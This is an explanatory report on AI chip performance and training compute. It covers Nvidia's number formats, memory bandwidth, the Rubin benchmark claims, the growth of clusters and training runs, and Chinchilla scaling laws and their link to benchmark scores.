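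Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers partly because each output is the sum of many products, whose rounding errors tend to cancel. Developers keep sensitive quantities, such as running totals, in higher-precision formats.

Chips can gain little more speed from using fewer bits per number, as Epoch AI has pointed out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, which made chips about eight times faster by the rule of thumb that each halving doubles speed. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 1.

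4-bit numbers are hard to use because they can represent only 16 different values. Nvidia's 4-bit format works around this by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the total to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic in its November 2025 submissions to a standard training benchmark and met the accuracy requirements, so 4-bit training can work on the benchmark's models. Those models take far less training than a frontier model.

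Rubin has a mode that stores weights in about 3 bits, which saves memory and bandwidth, but the multiplication still runs at 8-bit speed. According to Ibarra and colleagues, each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and 512 weights share one table. The tensor core looks up the value and then multiplies with 8-bit numbers.

Dally is more optimistic about number formats. In his slides, he proposes spacing the available values logarithmically, which lowers the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number to 9%, compared with 33% for evenly spaced integers. In 2024 he expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from better formats, sparsity and data movement combined. More accurate 4-bit numbers would let developers move more of their work to 4 bits, but they can make that move only once on each chip.

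### Nvidia's own division of the gain

Dally has published the best-known breakdown of these gains. His 2023 slides compare the K20X, a 2012 GPU that performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations a second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. He divides this roughly 1,000-fold increase into four factors. His 2024 slides extend the comparison to the B200 and add a factor for die size.

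| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Share of H100 gain, log scale | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× |
| Complex instructions (mainly tensor cores) | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× |
| Die size | not listed | | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800×, rounded to 5,000× |

The factors multiply, so each one's share of the gain has to be calculated from logarithms. By this account, better manufacturing contributed only about an eighth of the gain up to the H100. Dally told the conference that "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation", according to StatNano (2023).

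This is Nvidia's account of its own products, and several of the factors are disputable. The weakest is sparsity, which doubles peak speed if two of every four weights are zero. Developers had to prune and retrain their models to use it, and Ibarra and colleagues write that "nobody used it". Without sparsity, the gain is 500-fold. Rubin applies sparsity to the numbers passing through the network instead, which needs no retraining, but Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

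Dally's factor of 16 for number formats is also larger than the speedup a format change alone usually brings. Going from 32 to 8 bits halves the number of bits twice, which gives a factor of four by Epoch AI's rule. Dally's figure is closer to the savings in the multiplier circuit, which grow with the square of the number of bits. His update for the B200 follows the rule, counting the step from 8 to 4 bits as a factor of two.

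A comparison at a fixed format gives quite a different division. Without tensor cores, the H100 performs about 66 trillion 32-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed with them and 17 times the speed of the K20X. The 1,000-fold gain then splits into:

- 17× from faster ordinary 32-bit arithmetic
- 15× from tensor cores and 16-bit numbers together
- 2× from the step to 8 bits
- 2× from sparsity

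The factor of 17, which reflects more transistors, a faster clock and higher power, is much larger than the 2.5 that Dally attributes to the manufacturing process. Neither way of dividing up the gain is uniquely correct, because the sources of gain depend on each other. Tensor cores, for example, need the transistors that a better process provides. Both breakdowns support Dally's main point that most of the gain came from changes in what the chips compute and how they compute it. These changes are harder to repeat than another step in manufacturing.

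### Memory that can't keep up

AI chips keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The short distance allows thousands of connections, so more data can flow at once. Newer generations have faster connections and more stacks.

Moving data still takes a lot of energy. In Dally's 2023 figures, reading one 32-bit number from conventional external memory takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times the energy of multiplying it. Reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes 5 picojoules. A chip is therefore efficient only if it fetches a number once and uses it many times.

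*Arithmetic intensity* measures this reuse. It is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory, and it limits how fast the program can run:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Take the product of two square matrices with n rows and columns of 16-bit numbers. It needs 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write a third, each with n² numbers of two bytes, which makes 6n² bytes in total. The intensity is 2n³ / 6n², or n/3. Large matrices therefore reuse their data more than small ones. With n = 300, the intensity is 100 operations per byte, and the chips in the specification table could reach the following speeds:

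| Chip | Operations per byte needed for peak speed | Attainable speed at 100 operations per byte (trillion/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 29 | 21 | 100% |
| V100 | 139 | 90 | 72% |
| A100 | 156 | 200 | 64% |
| H100 | about 290 | 340 | 34% |
| B200 | about 310 | 800 | 32% |

For this product, the B200 is at most 38 times as fast as the P100, although its peak speed is almost 120 times as high. Tensor cores caused the largest jump in the arithmetic intensity needed to reach peak speed, since the V100 had six times the P100's arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Shorter number formats don't widen the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth in the same way, because a chip can fetch four times as many numbers per second if they are stored in 4 bits instead of 16.

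The biggest matrix products in training still have far more intensity than any chip in the table requires, at about 2,700 operations per byte for n = 8,192. The layer with 512 input lists from NVIDIA's guide has an intensity of 315, which was more than twice what the V100 needed but is barely enough for the B200.

The small operations between matrix products benefit least from faster arithmetic, because they do very little of it per byte of data moved. In the BERT measurements by Ivanov and colleagues, matrix products took 61% of the running time. If a new chip doubled the speed of those products and left everything else unchanged, training would run only 1.44 times as fast. Even infinitely fast matrix products would make it no more than 2.6 times as fast. Better software has since reduced the other 39%, but whatever remains still limits the speedup in the same way.

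Memory bandwidth has grown faster in Nvidia's best chips than in the average AI chip, where it doubled only every four years. From the P100 to Rubin, it grew about 30-fold in ten years. The latest step is the largest, with Rubin's bandwidth 2.8 times that of the GB300, according to Ibarra and colleagues. But SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that latency, the delay before requested data arrives, hasn't improved at all between generations. This mainly affects how quickly a model can produce text for a single user.

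### Faster links between chips

Large models don't fit into the memory of one chip. According to Dally's 2023 slides, a single copy of GPT-4's parameters takes up 20 GPUs. Chips that share a model have to exchange intermediate results at every layer, and each chip is idle while it waits for data from the others. Faster links between chips shorten this wait, which raises the speed a chip achieves in practice but not its peak speed.

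The H100 can send and receive a combined 0.9 TB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between neighbouring GPUs, and the B200 doubles this to 1.8 TB/s. Nvidia has also increased the number of GPUs that NVLink connects, from eight in a standard H100 server to 72 in a Blackwell rack. Data that leaves the rack travels much more slowly. Nvidia's GB300 has a network connection of 800 gigabits a second, or 0.1 TB/s, in each direction, a ninth of what NVLink carries each way. Rubin has two such connections per GPU, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

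### Nvidia's claims for Rubin

When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, it claimed that training would need a quarter as many GPUs as before, and that Rubin would run models with ten times the throughput at a tenth of the cost per token. It attributed these gains to the whole system of processors, links and software (NVIDIA, 2026). Later results allow a partial check of these claims.

For training, the best evidence comes from MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality. Companies test their own systems under common rules, so the results are more comparable than marketing figures but not fully independent. The benchmark for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 covers only a short stretch of training. In the November 2026 round, 1,024 Rubin GPUs finished it in 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s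 took 8.03 minutes, according to IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report. Rubin was thus 1.9 times as fast, which agrees with the "up to 2x" that NVIDIA (2026) announced for this round.

Rubin also has 1.6 times the rated power of the GB300, so its performance per watt of rated power in this test was only about 1.2 times as high. Rated power only approximates what the systems actually drew.

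The cloud company CoreWeave found a larger gain over the older GB200. Its Rubin system was 2.7 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 with 256 GPUs, and 1.9 times as fast at training the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B with 72 GPUs. All of these results fall short of the fourfold speedup needed to train a model in the same time with a quarter of the GPUs. A larger model might benefit more from Rubin's memory and links, but nobody has published such a test. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* warns against treating the results as comparisons of chips alone, because servers, networks and software differ between submissions.

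How much faster a new chip runs models depends heavily on which older chip and software it is compared with. Ibarra and colleagues examined CoreWeave's measurements of an early Rubin system, which they had not verified themselves. The tenfold gain in output per megawatt appeared only against a GB200 running 2025 software, and only at one text-generation speed. Against a GB300 running software from July 2026, the gain was about twofold at low speeds and about fourfold at 200 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's own figures vary even more. It reported gains of 2.5 to 3.7 times over the GB300 in the September 2026 MLPerf inference round. For AI agents working on code, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims 30 times the throughput per megawatt, and Hardwareluxx cites a company presentation that gives a factor of 67.

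All these comparisons depend on when the chips were tested, because software keeps improving after a chip is released. NVIDIA reports that software updates raised the training speed of GB300 systems by half in six months, with no change to the hardware. Rubin will probably improve in the same way, so its early results may understate what the chip can do. Comparing a new chip on current software with year-old results from its predecessor will also overstate the new chip's advantage.

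## From one chip to a frontier training run

Training compute has grown much faster than chip speed. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that the compute used to train notable models had grown 4.1× a year since 2010. Epoch counts a model as notable if it set a record, drew many citations or users, or was historically important. A later Epoch fit to 428 notable models gives 4.7× a year, although Epoch's headline figure is 4.4×.

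Growth at the frontier has slowed somewhat. The 2024 study counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The compute of these models grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to 2024, but only 4.2× a year after 2018. The second figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3×. Language models started small and caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020. Since then, the compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI.

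If training compute grows 5× a year, it takes 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold. If chip speed doubles every two years, it grows only about 7-fold in that time (2^(5.7/2)). The remaining factor of about 1,400 has to come from more chips, longer runs and better utilisation.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show how quickly the largest runs have grown:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
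|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 680 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1,600 |

Epoch AI describes the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known. Its list of estimates ends in September 2025, and no comparable estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Some of the listed figures are little more than informed guesses. For example, Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the probable compute of an earlier, smaller Claude model. The estimate is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

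From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew 1,600-fold in just over five years, or 4.2× a year. This is slower than the 5× trend partly because GPT-3 was an unusually high starting point, with almost three times the compute of any earlier model on the list.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

To find out where the growth came from, Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor, using 63 frontier models released since 2018. For chip speed, it used the peak speed in the number format the developers trained with, or in the most likely format if they hadn't published it.

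| Factor | Yearly growth | 80% interval | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.52 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.43 | 33% |

Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the total of 1.29.

The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, but Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same group of models is 4.17×. They differ because many developers publish only some of these details, so each trend covers a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the direct estimate. Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute, with a share of 24% at 4.17× a year and 21% at the 5× a year seen in frontier language models.

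The result is fairly stable under other choices. If only the five largest models at any time count as frontier, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting the data in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year, probably because the earliest runs then include chips without tensor cores.

Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main calculation because it had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose about 1.1× a year, which would account for 7% of the growth, but the 90% interval runs from 0% to 12%. Utilisation also has little room to rise. A developer that went from 40% to 100% would get a one-time gain of 2.5×, equal to about seven months of growth at 5× a year.

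### The growth of clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. Peak speed among these leading clusters grew 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year.

At the start of 2019, the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100s. By March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 H100s and H200s and was more than 50 times as fast as Summit. Companies' systems grew 2.7× a year, while those of governments and universities grew 1.9×. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so these rates could shift if more owners published details of their systems.

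Clusters have continued to grow since then. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That rate of 3.3× a year is based on only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch AI simulated the errors in its data, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. The largest data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027.

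If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one 90-day training run with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the run would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would lead to a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, so staying on that trend would take nearly the whole site for three months.

The size of the largest data centres is a poor guide to the size of training runs, because developers rarely devote an entire site to one run. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI. Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed.

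### How much credit better chips deserve

The logarithmic shares describe the growth that took place, but we can't use them to estimate how much slower growth would have been with worse chips, because chip quality also affects how many chips a developer can use.

Part of the growth in cluster size probably also depended on better chips. An H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100 at 16-bit precision, so xAI would have needed 1.6 million V100s to match the 200,000 newer chips in Colossus. At their rated power, the V100s alone would have drawn about 475 megawatts, compared with 140 for 200,000 H100s. All of Colossus, including cooling and networking, needed about 300 megawatts. With V100s, xAI would also have had eight times as many chips to connect and repair, and would probably have built a much slower cluster instead.

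But faster chips also cost more, and a developer with a fixed budget can't buy as many of them. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9× a year while their speed grew 2.5×, so speed per dollar grew only 1.3×. The share of the growth that one credits to better chips depends on which of these rates one uses:

| Measure of chip progress | Yearly growth | Share of cluster growth | Share after adding 1.4× a year for longer runs |
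|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 51% | about 37% |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 32% | about 23% |
| Speed per dollar | 1.3× | 30% | about 22% |

The 37% is higher than Epoch AI's 27% because chip speed grew faster in new clusters than in training runs. Developers often train on clusters that are a few years old, which may explain the difference.

For a developer limited by money, speed per dollar is the most relevant measure, and by that measure better chips again account for a little under a quarter of the growth. Their indirect effect is harder to estimate. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which larger clusters produced more capable models, which attracted users and investment for still larger clusters. Investors might have been less willing to pay for that growth if computing had stayed as expensive as it was in 2019. If so, better chips contributed more than a quarter,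 though nobody has measured how much more.

### Splitting one model across many chips

A cluster is useful for training only if its chips can work on the same model. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split the work across chips, usually by combining several methods.

In *tensor parallelism*, several chips each hold part of every weight matrix and compute part of every product. They must combine their results within each layer, so developers mostly use this method among chips with very fast links, such as the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack.

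In *pipeline parallelism*, each group of chips holds a different set of layers and passes its results to the next group. The later groups are idle at first, and the earlier ones finish before the rest. If the software splits a batch into m pieces and sends them through p groups, each group works for m steps, but the whole pass takes m + p − 1 steps. With 8 groups and 32 pieces, each group is idle for 7 of 39 steps, or 18% of the time. Splitting the batch into more pieces reduces the idle time, but chips process smaller pieces less efficiently.

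In *data parallelism*, the cluster holds many copies of the model, and each copy processes different text. After every batch, the cluster averages the copies' gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. Clusters have to grow mostly by adding copies, because splitting one copy across more chips requires those chips to exchange data at every layer.

An example shows why adding copies of the model eventually stops being worthwhile. By the 6ND formula, a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, needs about 10^20 FLOP to train on a batch of 16 million tokens. At 40% utilisation, this takes 24 seconds on 10,000 H100s and 2.4 seconds on 100,000. If each copy occupies 100 chips, each chip holds 20 GB of gradients in 16-bit numbers and has to send about twice that amount, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the totals. Over a network link of 50 GB per second, this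 exchange takes 0.8 seconds however many copies there are. That is short compared with 24 seconds of computing but is a third of 2.4 seconds. Software can run much of the exchange during the backward pass, but that pass is shorter on a larger cluster.

Larger batches would help because each chip would compute for longer between exchanges. Beyond a certain size, though, extra text in a batch improves the weights less and less. Erdil (2024) estimated that frontier training might reach the limits of data movement in about three years, although much larger batches could delay this.

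Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. While training its OPT model in 2021 and 2022, Meta couldn't run a cluster of 128 servers for more than a day or two without a failure that engineers had to find and fix. With eight chips per server, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 100 times as many servers. If they were equally reliable, the cluster would fail every 15 to 30 minutes. Training software regularly saves the weights and restarts from the latest copy, so each failure wastes the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart. At this scale, a run is practical only if the hardware is more reliable or the software can replace a failed server without stopping the others.

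OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance. Training across sites avoids the limits of a single building, but the links between sites are slower than those within a site.

Communication and failures partly explain why large runs achieve only 30–50% of peak speed. Still, Epoch AI's small sample shows no decline in utilisation as clusters grew. Better software and networks have apparently made up for the extra communication so far.

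### The longest sensible training run

A developer can also train for longer on the same chips, but at some point it is more effective to wait for better ones. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates where that point lies.

Suppose a developer with a fixed budget wants the most compute by a deadline T and has to choose a starting time S. Computing power per dollar grows exponentially at a rate g, so the compute per dollar by the deadline is proportional to:

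e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor rises with a later start because the chips are better, and the second falls because the run is shorter. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives:

T − S = 1/g

The best length is therefore one divided by the rate of improvement. The same reasoning applies to better algorithms, which make each operation more useful, and to growing budgets. Their rates simply add to g:

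| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms, updated rates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The last row comes from a later Epoch AI analysis, which assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×. It leaves out growing budgets because developers can add newly bought chips mid-run, so they don't have to delay the start to benefit from a larger budget. Algorithms are harder to change once training has begun. The 90% interval is wide, at 6 to 14 months, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress differ.

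The formula also shows that the optimum is very broad. At the updated rates, a one-year run still achieves 94% of the best possible result and a three-month run achieves 67%, but a two-year run achieves only 46%. The argument therefore works better as a rough upper limit on training time than as a recommendation.

The model describes developers' behavior poorly. It implies that the best run length stays constant if progress is steady, but frontier runs have become 1.4× longer each year since 2020. Developers also don't seem to time their runs around new chips. New chip generations arrive a year or more apart, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware, and leading designs stay in use for frontier training for years after release. Chips also keep their value after a run ends, whereas the model counts their whole cost against a single run. A developer that can rent a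 large cluster for a short time has even less reason to train slowly.

Sevilla and colleagues defend the fixed deadline by pointing to competition. Many developers start runs at different times, and in any quarter the developer whose run is closest to the best length will release the largest model. But competition also gives developers a reason to finish early, and according to Erdil, runs rarely exceed six months.

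Even so, run length can't keep growing at 1.4× a year for long. Epoch AI calculates that frontier runs would reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a one-year limit and gives a date of 2029. It also estimates that training compute would have grown 3.2× a year if every frontier run had lasted exactly a year, compared with 4.8× for the actual runs. To maintain the old pace once run lengths stop growing, developers would have to expand their training clusters about one and a half times as fast each year. They could do this temporarily by giving training a larger share of their chips, which Epoch AI thinks could sustain growth of 5× a year for another one to two years.

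### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The growth rates describe the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about three times its compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that time.

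GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest example. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it estimates used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

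Epoch AI attributes this to progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model for reasoning and other tasks. Until 2024, post-training typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. New methods then made post-training so effective that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. This is a rough estimate from limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

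OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time, training data and compute for the necessary experiments, and its competitors were gaining ground. Epoch AI inferred these reasons from outside the company, since OpenAI hasn't published its compute figures.

The comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, because its total research compute grew between 2024 and 2025. Developers can also use a large model to generate training text for a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

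Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training compute was growing so fast that within about a year it would no longer be a small part of the total. Further growth would then require larger training runs overall. No published estimate of GPT-6's training compute yet confirms or contradicts this forecast.

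## What more training compute does to capability

More training compute reliably lowers a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives a loss of 2.3. Researchers average this over text that the model didn't see in training. Users care whether a model can answer questions and complete tasks, and those abilities are much harder to predict from compute.

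### The scaling law

The best-known formula for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is the irreducible loss. It remains however large N and D become, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

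Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a coloured chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got different values:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

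The original fit was off because the fitting software stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. That fit's constants imply that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but two other methods in the same paper gave about 20. The new fit also gives about 20, so it is probably the better guide.

The formula corrected an influential earlier result. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly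 every task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out embeddings, which make up a large part of a small model, and trained only small models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), based on over 900 training runs, also puts this first among the causes.

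The better split between parameters and training data improved models as much as using 1.75 to 4 times the compute would have, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). More compute can still make up for a poor split. DeepMind's *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022) notes that Google's PaLM had far too many parameters for the compute used to train it, but outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks because it used about five times as much compute.

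### What one doubling does to the loss

Training compute C is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget who chooses N has also chosen D. To find the best choice, we can replace D in the formula with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

Because α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to one half. Parameters and tokens then grow at almost the same rate, and the best ratio between them barely changes, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. Putting the best N and D back into the formula gives the loss as a function of compute alone:

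L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Pearce and Song calculate a γ of 0.155 for the original fit and 0.178 for the new one. Doubling compute therefore cuts the reducible loss, L − E, by about 10% under the original fit (2^(−0.155) = 0.90) and 12% under the new one (2^(−0.178) = 0.88).

The effect on the total loss is much smaller. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the new fit predicts a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Doubling the compute lowers the predicted loss to 1.956, a fall of less than 1%. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.1%.

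| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10× | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000× | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, about a third. Developers therefore have to keep multiplying compute to sustain the same proportional rate of improvement, and the absolute gains still shrink. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 87 times the compute, depending on the fit. At the frontier's growth rate of 5× a year, halving it would take two and a half to three years. If compute grew only as fast as chip speed, doubling every two years, it would take 11 to 13 years.

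The last row of the table is roughly the scale of Grok 4, which by Epoch AI's estimate used about 850 times Chinchilla's compute. That row is a long extrapolation from models with at most 16 billion parameters. Even at Chinchilla's scale, the two fits give different estimates of the reducible loss, 0.23 in the original and 0.16 in the new one. Small errors in E, the irreducible loss, matter more as the loss approaches E.

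The form of the equation can also be improved. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Hoffmann's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula couples model size and data. On one collection of training runs, the new formula roughly halved the prediction error within the range of the data. Far outside that range, it did little better than Hoffmann's when both were fitted to the full grid of runs, but its error was about a sixth as large when both were fitted to an L-shaped subset.

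### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmarks usually mark each answer right or wrong, so steady improvement in prediction can raise scores very unevenly. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a problem right. If its error rate per step starts at 40% and halves five times, its score on such problems rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60%, 78% and 88%. The first and last halvings each add about 10 points and the middle three add 18 to 25 each, so the scores form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the number of halvings.

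A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it gives the correct answer the highest probability. It can raise that probability from 20% to 45% without gaining a mark if it gives a wrong answer 50%. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this kind of scoring as one reason researchers have struggled to predict the capabilities of frontier models from scale.

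Researchers therefore often predict accuracy in two steps, first predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. In one version, they train a series of small models with about 1% of the target model's compute. They measure the loss only on the correct answers to the benchmark questions, which is more relevant than the loss on all text, and convert it into accuracy. Other studies predict scores directly from scale. According to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Owen (2024) found that scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, follow an S-shaped curve and are predictable.

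These relationships often fail for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Models with the same loss can have different skills. *Forecasting Downstream Performance* cites a 2023 study in which models with identical pre-training loss differed substantially on later tasks. Training data is one reason for such differences. A model trained on more code, for example, may be better at programming but no better at predicting text overall. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar capabilities if the mix of training data is the same, even when their architectures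 differ.

### Mertens and colleagues on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate of how much compute improves scores. The three MIT researchers collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated compute with the 6ND formula.

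They fitted an S-shaped curve by working with *log-odds*. A score of y has odds of y/(1 − y), so a score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Their regression has the form:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field, using three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage at equal compute, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". This advantage could come from better data, better engineering or help from a larger "teacher" model. The remainder is specific to each model.

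Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain 14–18%, and almost half is specific to individual models. Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that it accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

Between these two models, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. By this account, compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement, while shared progress added 0.7 and developer effects added 0.3. Model-specific effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than other OpenAI models.

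The regression also expresses differences in efficiency as multiples of compute:

| Difference | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress between the first and last periods | 7.5× |
| DeepSeek compared with small developers | 2.3× |
| Microsoft compared with small developers | 60.5× |
| A developer's efficient models compared with its inefficient ones (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41× |

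These gaps are large, but training compute varied more. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Efficiency matters most for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. Part of that gain may come from teacher models, because the 6ND formula leaves out the compute used to train them.

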